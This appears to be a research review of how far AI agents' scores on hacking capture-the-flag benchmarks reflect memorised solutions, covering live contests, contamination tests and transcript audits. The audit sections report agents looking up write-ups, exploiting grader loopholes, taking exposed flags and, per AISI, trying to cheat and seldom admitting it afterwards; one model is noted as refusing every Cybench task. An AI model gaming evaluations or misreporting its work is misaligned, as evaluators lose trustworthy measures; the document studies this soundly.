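NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box event in November 2025, had a separate category for AI-assisted teams. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 120 of these teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of the 36 tasks. The AI-assisted teams solved 3.2 times as many tasks on average as the human-only teams, but the ratio was 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that the best human team solved all 36 tasks and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. There were three tasks that no AI-assisted team solved.

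*CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a player's account from the security company Include Security, reports that 16 teams solved every task in the 2026 competition at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference. A year earlier, only the winner had come close. The top ten teams in 2026 had fully automated the work, and their agents solved most tasks within minutes of release. The player solved almost every task using Claude Code with Opus 4.6, a one-line prompt and occasional steering.

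Remembered solutions are unlikely to explain this result. The tasks were new, the agents solved them before anyone could have posted a write-up, and even a simple scaffold worked. Include Security says the tasks were not much easier than the year before, although it gives no measurement. The agents did benefit from the event's easy-to-medium difficulty because, as Include Security points out, tasks at that level are likely to be minor variations on published work. Recall of techniques could therefore explain much of their success, but here it transferred to new tasks, and it is part of what a public benchmark is supposed to measure.

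Include Security reports that agents still can't solve most tasks by themselves at the hardest competitions, such as hxp and DEF CON. Players from Organizers, a strong team, told the company that agents struggle more with breaking symmetric ciphers than with most tasks because fewer write-ups exist, and that they also have trouble with poorly documented software. If the players are right, agents do best where the most material has been published, as we would expect if they rely on recalling known techniques. But this is the impression of a few players, and these topics might be inherently harder.

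Other results from 2026 are consistent with this. Qiushi reports in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* that a team of Claude agents solved 40 of the 44 tasks at BearcatCTF without human help and came 20th out of 362 teams. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and scaffold on the new tasks from a live event. The best combination would have come second among the top ten human teams, at a cost of $96.32. With weaker models, every scaffold did about equally badly, which suggests that CTFusion's low live scores were due more to its models than to its scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER.

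Two other contests used larger systems instead of puzzles. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, held by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven automated systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code for flaws that the organisers had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* announced that they had found 54 of the 70 known flaws, though Shapira gives the final count as 54 of 63. The rate at the previous year's semifinal was 37%. Planted flaws have no published solutions, so the rise is progress on new problems. But these systems combine language models with older tools such as automated random testing, and the result doesn't show how much the models contributed. The security company Tenzai won a three-month contest in 2026 to find flaws in live networks, but its win doesn't show how much the models contributed either. Tenzai used open-weight models from Z.ai,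 according to Metz in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*.

### Human help

Many live entries involved people, while benchmark agents work alone, so live results can overstate what a model can do by itself. At NeuroGrid, humans oversaw the agents throughout. Reworr and colleagues pasted some tasks into ChatGPT by hand and showed it the error message when a solution failed. Their help was slight, since they made only two requests for each of the three tasks they describe in detail, but an unattended agent would have had to detect the error itself.

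Other entries had less help. At AI vs. Humans, the Anthropic researcher in charge started Claude 32 minutes late, then went back to moving into a new flat while Claude solved the tasks. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd instead of 30th if it had started on time.

The contribution of agents is hardest to measure when strong players use strong agents. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents. Fifteen teams completed every task, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. But the tasks, the teams and their preparation all changed over those years, and Help Net Security says that the data can't separate these causes. The best teams may also have adopted agents early because they were already strong.

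### Selective reporting

People who publish live results also choose which events to enter and which results to announce. Reworr and colleagues picked their three competitions. Qiushi's result is self-reported. The 12-combination study highlights its best combination, and the NeuroGrid headlines are about the best of 120 AI-assisted teams, about 27% of which solved nothing. This selection doesn't make the best results false, but they show what an agent can do with skilled users, while a benchmark average shows what a typical run achieves. Comparing the two would hide any drop on new tasks.

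An agent's rank also depends on when it is measured. At the Airbnb event, Claude solved 13 tasks in the first hour and was in 4th place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper from CAI's developer, Alias Robotics, reports that CAI was 6th after three hours at AI vs. Humans and finished 21st. CAI left two-thirds of the tasks unsolved at Cyber Apocalypse, yet the paper counts that event among the competitions that CAI "systematically conquered". That result also contradicts the paper's conclusion that ordinary CTFs are a solved game.

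Some competitions are missing from the published record because they don't admit agents. EPFL (2026), the Swiss university that hosts LakeCTF, reports that this year's final barred language models. If harder competitions are more likely to do this, the published record will overrepresent competitions where agents do well.

An evaluator could avoid most of these problems by naming the events, the model and the budget in advance and publishing every result. Among the developers, Anthropic comes closest to this because its list includes two events at which Claude solved nothing, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic left any events out.

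## Controlled tests for remembered solutions

A live competition changes everything about a task at once, so a lower score could be due to either harder puzzles or the lack of remembered solutions. Other methods test for memorization more directly. Some search the training data or the model for traces of a benchmark. Others keep the task and change one thing, such as the agent's tools, the appearance of the code or the write-ups the model was trained on.

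### Traces in the training data

The simplest test is a text search. The tester cuts each benchmark task and its known write-ups into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and searches the training data for them. If enough runs from the bakery write-up turn up in one training document, the tester counts the task as exposed. The tester then estimates the contamination bonus by comparing scores on exposed and unexposed tasks, as in the worked example.

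Only the developer can run this search, except on the few models with public training data, such as Olmo. A search that finds nothing rules out near-exact copies, but not reworded ones like those Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo's training data. It can also miss a write-up that is just a Python script and never names the task. Searching for shorter runs of text would catch more of these cases but produce false matches, because many unrelated tasks share standard code for starting a server.

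Benchmark authors can make the search easier by adding canary strings, long random markers like those XBOW put in its files. A developer can discard every document that contains the marker, and anyone with access to the finished model can give it the first half of the marker and ask for the rest. If the missing half has 16 random hexadecimal digits, the chance of guessing it is about one in 18 quintillion. A correct completion almost certainly means the marker was in the training data, though it could have come from a page about canary strings rather than the benchmark.

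A failed completion is much weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the marker too rarely to memorise it, or the developer may have removed the marker and kept the surrounding text. The bigger problem with old CTF tasks is that players who post write-ups have no reason to copy the marker, and many posted theirs years before the benchmark existed. Canary strings work better for newly commissioned tasks because the author controls the first copy.

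Membership inference is a search for statistical signs that a model was trained on a particular text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and these probabilities tend to be higher for the tokens in text from its training data. The tester compares the average token probability in the bakery write-up with the average in write-ups from a competition held after the training cutoff. A higher average for the bakery write-up might mean that it was in the training data, or just that its author wrote in a plainer style. Comparing the write-up with paraphrases of it partly solves this problem.

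Another version of the test uses the order of the tasks in a benchmark file, which is usually arbitrary. If a model has never seen the file, the published order should be no more probable to it than any other, and there is only a one in 100 chance that it will rank above all of 99 random shuffles. The test can detect training on the benchmark file, but not training on scattered blog posts about the tasks.

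Developers can run membership inference on any of their models. Outsiders can run it on open-weight models, but commercial services often return too few probabilities for it. A negative result is only weak evidence that a document was absent from the training data, since a document that appeared once among trillions of words may leave a trace too faint to detect.

All three methods test for exposure. Even a clear positive result doesn't show whether the model uses what it saw when it attempts the task, or how much remembering it raises the score.

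### Asking for the answer without tools

A more direct test is to ask the model for the answer without giving it any way to work it out. Anyone who can use the model can run this test. Unlike the result of CTFusion's prompt experiment, the result doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran such a control in June and July 2026 on BOTS v1, a public dataset that the log-search company Splunk released in 2017. BOTS v1 is a defensive task in which the agent investigates two attacks on a fictional company, a website defacement and a ransomware infection, and answers questions about what happened. The 31 scored questions are worth 10,300 points in total.

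In the full test, the agent could search the company's logs, run code and make a few outside lookups, with a keyword filter to keep out competition write-ups. A wrong answer revealed a hint, which lowered its score. For 23 questions that depended on earlier ones, the agent also received the official answers to those earlier questions. In the control, the agent had no logs, web access or code tools. Kassianik and colleagues ran the control once with the earlier answers and once with the question alone.

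| Model | With tools | No tools, earlier answers given | No tools, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 18.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 18.9% | 13.1% |

Three models earned at least half the points without seeing any log entries. Each model answered the 31 questions only once, so its score has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points or more, and the three can't be reliably ranked against each other. But the gap between them and the other three models is too large to be due to chance.

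The models probably earned some of their points by guessing. A question about which common scanning tool an attacker used has only a few likely answers, but an IP address is very hard to guess. If guessing explained most of the result, Fable 5 should also have done well, since it is a strong model that scored 88.4% with tools. Its low score in this test suggests that guessing adds perhaps 15 points and that the top three models earned most of their remaining points from memory.

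That inference is weakened by the possibility that Fable 5 declined to answer where other models guessed. It refused every Cybench task in the same study, and Kassianik and colleagues don't report refusals in the control. Luna and Terra also scored low, but they are smaller and might be worse at guessing as well as at remembering. Kassianik and colleagues describe the spread as consistent with contamination but not as evidence of how it happened.

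The earlier answers added about 27 points for Sol and 25 for Opus 4.8, but only 7 for GPT-5.5. They could help by narrowing the possible next answers, or by giving the model enough detail to recognise the case.

Subtracting the control score from the full score gives the part that demonstrably needed the tools, which is 14 points for Sol and 68 for Fable 5. This difference may understate a model's skill, because a model that remembers an answer might also have found it in the logs. Sol's full score is higher, but Fable 5's is much better evidence of investigative skill because far more of it demonstrably needed the tools.

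Memory also seems to have added little to the scores with tools. The three models with high recall averaged 88.8%, and the three with low recall averaged 88.1%. This comparison is fragile because it depends on which runs are used. Kassianik and colleagues reran the GPT-5.6 models later in July, after OpenAI had verified their account, and all three scored 12 to 14 points lower on BOTS v1, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. With the later runs, the high-recall models average 84.6% and the low-recall models 79.2%. A five-point gap could easily be due to chance, since there are only six models and they differ in ability.

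A BOTS answer is a fixed fact, much like a flag that never changes. The equivalent control for a CTF benchmark would give the model each task's name and description and ask for the flag. This would detect memorised flags but not memorised attacks, since a model could remember how to solve a task without remembering its flag. To detect memorised attacks, a tester could ask the model how to solve the named task before showing it any files, then compare the reply with the write-up. Kassianik and colleagues tested models on 39 Cybench tasks in the same study but report no such control for them, although it would take only 39 short prompts per model.

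### Changing the code but not the solution

Another way to test for remembered solutions is to disguise a task that the model can already solve. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, built a tool called Evolve-CTF that rewrites the Python code in a puzzle without changing what the code does, so the same attack works on every version. In Dynastic, a Cybench task, the program encrypts a message by shifting each letter by its position in the text. Evolve-CTF can rename all the functions and surround them with useless code, but shifting the letters back still reveals the flag.

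The experiment used 16 tasks, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF, with 24 versions of each. Honarvar and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3 Max, Kimi K2, MiniMax M2.1 and Mistral's Magistral Medium. They also ran four of these models with high reasoning, for 13 configurations in all, but the setting made little difference. Each configuration attempted every version five times, with three flag submissions and 200,000 tokens per run. Each percentage below covers 1,040 runs.

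| Change to the code | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| Rename every variable, function and class | 97.3% |
| Add irrelevant comments | 97.0% |
| Add inert conditions and error handling | 95.1% |
| Add unused functions | 94.3% |
| Add loops that never run | 88.5% |
| Add all four kinds of clutter | 64.0% |
| Rename, then add all four | 55.7% |
| Obfuscate with PyObfuscator | 28.4% |
| Add inert conditions, then obfuscate (the hardest version) | 22.9% |

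Renaming had no measurable effect on success, and adding one kind of clutter had little. Combining all four kinds cut success by about a third, even though Honarvar and colleagues limited the insertions to keep the combined version about as long as the others. The agents responded by searching the code for revealing function names and reading the lines around them. Across all models, they made 8,776 tool calls on the cluttered versions, compared with 4,440 on the originals.

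PyObfuscator lowers the agents' success rate much more, to 28.4%. It renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the program into unreadable data. The 28.4% figure still overstates how well the agents cope with unreadable code, because three of the 16 tasks only require them to run a program, which works just as well when the code is unreadable. If the agents solved those three every time, they solved the other 13 only about 12% of the time.

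That figure suggests that models rarely recalled memorised flags on these 13 tasks, a point Honarvar and colleagues don't discuss. The flag should be the same in every version, since the program still does the same thing. An agent that knew the flag could have submitted it without reading the obfuscated code, and it had three tries, so success should have stayed high if models had memorised many of the flags. Of all failures in the experiment, 97.9% came from running out of tokens and only 1.1% from submitting three wrong flags. Models may still have memorised some flags but needed to see the original code to remember them, or been reluctant to submit a flag they hadn't checked.

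### Why renaming and obfuscation can't settle it

The agents' success after renaming is evidence against recall of surface text. An agent that replayed a memorised script would call functions by their old names, and the script would crash. But an agent that remembers the idea behind Dynastic can write the same few lines as before once it notices that the renamed program shifts letters by position. A score of 97.3% could therefore reflect this kind of memory just as well as skill.

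The tasks were also very easy. Honarvar and colleagues needed tasks that models could already solve, so they kept only those that Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 solved reliably, which excluded 16 of the 18 Cybench tasks with Python solutions. One of the remaining InterCode tasks requires the agent to remove a line that makes the program quit early, and another requires it to call a function named print_flag. Most models could probably solve these without having seen a write-up. Repeating the experiment on the harder Cybench tasks would be more informative, because memory is more likely to matter there and newer models can now solve many of them.

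Obfuscation has the opposite problem, because it makes a task harder for everyone. Even an expert who had never seen the puzzle would have to decompress the program first. Honarvar and colleagues describe two runs of DeepSeek V3.2 on the same obfuscated task that ended differently for reasons unrelated to memory. In both, the agent recognised the compression and wrote a script to reverse it. One script worked, and the agent solved the task easily. The other had a syntax error, and by the time the agent had fixed it, too few tokens were left to finish.

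To separate the two effects, a tester could make the same changes to new tasks. Suppose an alteration raises difficulty by d and wipes out a share r of the memory bonus c. In log-odds, the falls would be:

fall on old tasks = d + rc

fall on new tasks = d

The difference between the two drops in success, rc, is the part of the memory bonus that the alteration removed. If obfuscation raises difficulty by 1 and removes all of a 1.5 bonus, success falls by 2.5 on old tasks and by 1 on new ones. Renaming probably adds almost no difficulty and removes almost none of the bonus, so neither score changes much and a bonus of 1.5 would go undetected. Honarvar and colleagues had no new tasks, so their experiment can't measure the bonus.

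Altering a task can even raise success. CTF-Dojo, the training environment that Zhuo and colleagues built from old competition tasks, can change port numbers, file paths and flags between attempts and insert useless code. With four attempts per task, these changes raised the number of tasks solved from 169 to 211 for Qwen3-Coder and from 156 to 217 for DeepSeek-V3. This is partly because a language model had set up the tasks automatically, and the changes sometimes repaired a faulty setup.

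### Showing an agent the write-up

CTF-Dojo also provides a rough measure of how much a write-up helps. Zhuo and colleagues ran six models on its 658 tasks, first without write-ups and then with them in the prompt as hints. They removed the flags from the write-ups, so the agent still had to carry out the attack. The average number of solved tasks rose from 168 to 217. Qwen3-14B had the largest relative gain, 64%, going from 85 tasks to 139.

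These gains look small because only 150 of the tasks had a matching write-up. If all 49 extra solves came from those 150, the write-up turned a failure into a success on about a third of them. If those tasks were also as hard as the rest, the average model would have solved about 26% of them without the write-up and 58% with it, a gain of about 1.4 in log-odds.

A write-up in the prompt should help more than one partly remembered from training, so 1.4 is probably a high estimate of what remembering the solution path could have added for these models. It is still larger than the 0.93 gap that CTFusion found between old and live tasks. By the same estimate, the models failed about four in ten tasks even with the write-up in the prompt, so an agent that knows the solution path can evidently still fail by making mistakes in carrying it out.

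These are estimates from totals, because Zhuo and colleagues don't give results for the 150 tasks alone. Some of the change could also be ordinary variation between runs.

### Training on other tasks' write-ups

If a model trains on write-ups for one set of tasks and improves on another, the improvement can't come from remembered answers, as long as the two sets don't overlap.

The same research team has run two experiments of this kind, one with CTF-Dojo and one without any working tasks. For the second, *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,188 write-ups covering 4,610 tasks and used DeepSeek-V3 to simulate both sides of a hacking session. One copy of the model played the contestant and saw only the task. The other played the computer and had the write-up and the flag. It made up a plausible response to each command and could give a hint if the contestant got stuck.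 Sessions became training data if they ended with the correct flag and passed checks on format and on agreement with the write-up.

Both experiments trained Qwen3 models and tested them on the same three public benchmarks. The results below are for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, with one attempt per task.

| | Before training | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts | – | 9,464 simulated | 486 real |
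| InterCode-CTF | 60.0% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All tasks | 20.3% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo report gains of up to 13.1 and 11.6 percentage points, respectively. Elsewhere, both papers also give 22.0% as the starting score, and Cyber-Zero's conclusion puts its best gain at 11.4 points. With that baseline, CTF-Dojo's gain would be 9.9 points. The improvement is substantial either way, but the difference between the two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

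To remove benchmark material from Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues excluded write-ups from every competition that the benchmarks covered. Filtering by competition rather than by text should catch reworded solutions as well as exact copies. It might miss a write-up labelled with the wrong competition, or a task that organisers reused under another name.

The CTF-Dojo team removed three overlapping tasks by hand. This protects against training on test tasks the researchers recognised, but other tasks from the same competitions could have remained in the training data. If those included old CSAW tasks, part of the gain on NYU CTF Bench could be shallow generalisation. The Cyber-Zero gains are therefore stronger evidence of learned skill, even though they came from training on simulated sessions.

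Cyber-Zero's similar gains across benchmarks are also evidence against a leak. In log-odds, they were about 1.1 on InterCode-CTF, 1.2 on NYU CTF Bench and 1.4 on Cybench. A leak from one benchmark should make its gain stand out, and none does. The Cybench figure is very uncertain, however, because it is based on a rise from two solved tasks to seven.

What the models learned is less clear, but some of it was how to use the scaffold. SWE-agent-LM-7B, a small model trained to fix software faults, scored 0% on InterCode-CTF before Cyber-Zero training because it couldn't follow the instructions, and 46.2% afterwards. It presumably had some of the necessary security knowledge before the training but couldn't apply it in the test.

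Learning the scaffold can't be the whole explanation, though. When Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on only 10% of the Cyber-Zero tasks, it scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below the untrained model's 60.4% in the same comparison. Trained on all the tasks, it scored 73.6%. A tenth of the data should have been enough to learn the command format, so the model probably learned something about hacking from the wider range of tasks.

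Neither experiment rules out the possibility that the model had already memorized solutions before the experiment began. Qwen3's original training data may have included solutions to the benchmark tasks, and a model that gets better at running commands can also make better use of solutions it memorized earlier. Removing test tasks from the new training data doesn't remove those earlier memorized solutions. Testing the original model without tools would have helped, as would testing both the original and the newly trained model in a live competition. Zhuo and colleagues propose a live benchmark as future work in the CTF-Dojo paper.

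The experiments nonetheless weaken one part of the memorisation argument. More write-ups online could raise public scores by exposing models to the answers, but they can also help models learn techniques that work on tasks the write-ups don't cover. In either case, we would expect public scores to rise as the number of write-ups grows.

### New tasks built to match an old test

Kassianik and colleagues recommend using private or fresh tasks alongside public ones. They also point to *Benchmark Inflation*, a 2024 paper in which Jacob Haimes and colleagues proposed retrospective holdouts, sets of new questions written to match an existing public test. If the new questions are equivalent to the old ones, any model that scores higher on the old ones has an inflated score, and the gap measures the inflation.

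Showing that the two sets are equally difficult is hard. The natural check is to run models that finished training before the public test came out. These models have seen neither set, so they should score about the same on both if the difficulty matches. This works poorly for hacking, because language models from before 2022 or 2023 solve almost no professional CTF tasks, and if a model scores zero on both sets, there is no way to tell whether one is harder. A tester could instead match the tasks by human solving times, though those depend on who entered the competition.

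BOTS v1 has two successors, with 51 and 58 questions about new incidents, but Splunk released both in 2018, so they are just as exposed. None of the CTF benchmarks discussed so far has a retrospective holdout. The closest is the set of 20 new tasks that Palisade calibrated against older ones for AI vs. Humans.

For NYU CTF Bench, CSAW's own organisers could write the new tasks and keep them unpublished, but they would need many tasks. If a model solves about half of 40 old tasks and half of 40 new ones, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.9 in log-odds, as large as the whole CTFusion gap. If it solves 90% of each set, the margin is about 1.5, so even the memory bonus in the worked example would be barely detectable. Repeating each task many times would reduce the noise from individual attempts, but the 40 new tasks could still happen to suit the model better or worse than the old ones.

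## Audits of how agents obtained the flag

Measuring memorisation by comparing average scores on matched sets of old and new tasks requires many tasks. An audit can work with a single run because it uses the transcript, the record of everything the agent did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what a transcript can include, such as the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and the output of each tool. A score of 1 means only that the agent submitted the right flag, while the transcript also shows where the flag first appeared and what the agent had done by then.

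### What a transcript can separate

In the bakery task, different routes to the flag leave different traces.

| Route to the flag | Where the flag first appears | What happened before |
|---|---|---|
| Attack worked out during the run | the shop's reply | the agent requested order number 1 |
| Remembered attack (path recall) | the shop's reply | the agent requested order number 1 |
| Remembered flag (flag recall) | the model's own text | nothing the agent had read contained the flag |
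| Solution lookup | a web page | the agent searched for the task |
| Flag exposure | a stray file | no attack |

The first two rows are the same. An agent that works out the attack may explore for longer before using it, but so may an agent that remembers the attack and checks it first. Reviewers who read transcripts can therefore catch copied flags well but will often miss remembered methods.

An exposed flag doesn't by itself make a solve undeserved. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, require three things before they call a score misleading: the test made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. If the bakery's configuration file contains the flag but the agent never opens it, the solve still counts. They measure the inflation as

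G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. The second score usually has to come from another run with the shortcut removed. Without that run, an auditor can show that an agent copied a flag but not that it would otherwise have failed.

### Lookups and guesses on Cybench

In its late-2025 audit, CAISI searched logs that it had collected for other purposes. It found four Cybench solves that relied on online write-ups, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It found none by at least nine other models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The agents had no dedicated search tool and reached the write-ups through their ordinary command-line and programming tools.

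Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the audit for CAISI, report that these solves make up at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs, which implies roughly 1,300 logs in total. The percentage is low partly because the logs include failed runs and runs by older models that never found a write-up. Three lookups would be 7.5% of GPT-5's runs if it had attempted each of the 40 tasks once, but 0.75% if it had attempted each one ten times.

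CAISI distinguishes lookup from training contamination, and the audit does not report how many solves relied on training data, so the 0.3% does not measure memorisation.

There is some evidence in one of CAISI's charts that models had not memorised many Cybench flags. All 14 models in the chart tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none of the guesses was right. If the models had memorised many flags, some of these guesses should have succeeded. This evidence is weak because CAISI was looking for guesses pieced together from the task description, and its reviewers might have put a correct flag from memory in another category.

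The only exposed Cybench flag that CAISI reports is the one it had left in a configuration file.

CAISI calls all of this cheating, but its earlier instructions hadn't told the models not to look up Cybench flags or write-ups. According to its *Background* page, CAISI judges a solution by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model could have known that intent. This standard is right for deciding what a score measures, but it is a poor way to judge a model's honesty.

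CAISI has since restricted internet access in its hacking tests to package installation and a list of approved sites. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it didn't cut off all access because agents had legitimate uses for the internet, such as reading software documentation. Even package installation can reveal an answer, as it did in the web-search experiment by Lee and colleagues.

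### Loopholes in CVE-Bench

Grader loopholes were a bigger problem than lookups. In at least 4.8% of logs on CAISI's partly private version of CVE-Bench, the agent succeeded without using the intended flaw, 16 times the rate of lookups on Cybench. The audit covered 15 tasks. Several models, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4, found loopholes in the same few tasks, so exploiting a loophole didn't require the newest model.

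CAISI reported a single rate for the public and private tasks combined, so readers can't check whether keeping tasks private made any difference.

The benchmark's developers have themselves described two loopholes in it. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes one in tasks that required the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it directly. The developers found the problem when an agent built on GPT-4o kept solving a task that should have been hard for it. The fix, which affected three tasks, makes the server accept traffic only from the web application. Success rates fell by up to 10%.

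The other loophole affected nine tasks that involved attacking a database. The grader checked the database's log for a particular instruction, and an agent could pass by placing the instruction where it would never run. Agents must now extract data from a specific column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. Neither figure can be in percentage points on the full benchmark, because three tasks make up only 7.5% of it and nine make up 22.5%. They are probably relative falls, or falls on the affected tasks alone.

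The larger fall may also be partly because the new requirement is harder. Extracting data takes more work than showing that the database is vulnerable, so an agent that honestly exploited the flaw under the old rules might now fail.

Version 2.0 also generates new secrets when a test starts, in case the old ones are in training data. This has the same limits as changing a flag.

### Missed cases and false alarms

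People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so auditors use language models to search them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models review each transcript. Each model receives a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of each, the agent's score and the intended solution. It then rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful case.

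Early versions of the reviewers raised many false alarms on CTF tasks because organisers hide flags in many different ways. The reviewers became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the write-ups. Human checking removes the remaining false alarms but can't recover cases the reviewers missed, so CAISI warns that its counts may be too low.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) measured how often such reviewers miss cases in which an agent had improper access to the answer. They ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 over 1,081 transcripts from five benchmarks, including CVE-Bench, and had people label 333 of them. The AI reviewers caught between 39% and 75% of these cases, depending on which model did the reviewing and how the researchers combined the two verdicts. The published figures imply that only about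 a third of the most sensitive combination's alarms were correct.

On CVE-Bench, the reviewers raised false alarms on almost every transcript. Mohl and colleagues think this is because the tasks require agents to look for information they aren't supposed to have. Hacking tests may therefore be especially hard to audit automatically.

If CAISI's system missed cases at similar rates, the true number of Cybench lookups would be about 5 to 10 instead of 4, still less than 1% of the logs. CAISI's reviewers may have missed fewer cases because they had the intended solutions and a separate list of examples for each benchmark.

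Auditors can't rely on models to report their own cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat in some of its hacking runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating.

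These are attempts to cheat. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them. This makes copied flags a less likely explanation for the rising scores on AISI's own tasks, although the reviewers could have missed some cheating.

### How CTF-Abacus traces a flag

CAISI looked for particular kinds of cheating. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) instead tried to establish where every flag in their experiment came from. They tested their auditing system, CTF-Abacus (published in August 2026), on 240 tasks from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, a small set called CTFTiny and a collection of Hack The Box challenges.

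Six models made 1,435 attempts in total. Three were American (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) and three Chinese (Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2). All six used the D-CIPHER scaffold, and an attempt counted as a failure if it cost more than $3. The audit of each run has four main steps:

1. The system merges the records of D-CIPHER's planning agent and its helpers into one sequence in time order. Each step consists of an action and the response to it.
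2. An AI judge labels each step with a phase of the attack, such as gathering information or exploiting a flaw, and with the technique the agent used.
3. A fixed rule finds the first appearance of the correct flag and records whether it came from the test environment, an outside source or the model's own reasoning.
4. The judge identifies the first action that genuinely attacked the target, and the system checks whether it came before the flag.

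Suppose the agent in the bakery task requests order number 1 at step 14 and the flag appears in the reply. The solve counts as genuine. If the flag had already appeared in a configuration file at step 3, the solve would not count, even if the agent went on to carry out the attack.

The order of events matters because the same command can be part of a proper analysis or can print a flag that somebody left exposed. Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler method that classified the command that produced the flag by its keywords. It marked as suspicious 28.2% of the flags that followed an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was barely better than guessing.

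Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the runs separately as judges, which reduces the risk of a judge favouring agents from its own developer. The main results use Claude's labels. The judges had no official solutions, so they inferred what counted as an attack. People classified all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning.

### Where 1,056 flags came from

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The table combines the published counts with counts calculated from the percentages.

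| Origin | Flags | Share of recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived by reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Flag exposure | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recall from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Solution lookup | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked by the run's own context, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last four rows are the unsupported recoveries, 16.2% of the total. Recall and lookup together account for only 1.6% of all recoveries, and exposure was almost nine times as common. On this evidence, careless packaging inflates public CTF scores much more than copied flags do, and it could explain part of a gap between public and private scores.

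Security researchers judged 92 runs again without seeing the system's verdicts, and their judgments supported its distinction between attacks and exposures fairly well. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the exposures. Those percentages would fit 72 of 77 and 13 of 15 runs, so the check covered very few exposures. If the system was wrong in every disagreement, then at these rates about 50 of the 770 runs it called genuine solves were really exposures, and about 20 of the 151 it called exposures were genuine solves. Correcting for this would raise the number of exposures to about 180, which leaves the overall result much the same.

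The benchmarks differed considerably. The figures below are medians across the six models.

| Benchmark | Runs that recovered the flag | Recoveries that followed an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box set | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Unsupported recoveries ranged from 8.6% of the total on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. On InterCode-CTF, agents often recovered flags without an attack, but this is harder to interpret because the tasks are so easy that finding the right file may be the whole solution. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on trivial tasks even a person can't always tell an attack from a shortcut.

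A packaging mistake should expose the flag to every agent that looks in the right place. All six models obtained an exposed flag in only five tasks, which would account for 30 of the 151 cases. In the other tasks with exposed flags, at least one model took another route or failed. Among the 196 tasks that any model solved, 40.3% had both solves that followed an attack and solves that didn't. If the derived flags also count as supported, 33.2% were still mixed, and ten tasks (5.1%) had only unsupported solves. Maintainers could start by repairing those ten tasks.

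### Changes in scores and rankings

When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for flags that followed an attack, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6. They report these figures as percentages, but percentage points fit the data better. They excluded 47 unusable runs, which left 1,388. Agents recovered a flag in 76% of the 1,388 runs, and in 55% of the 1,388 they did so after an attack. The average fall is therefore about 21 percentage points, a relative fall of 27%.

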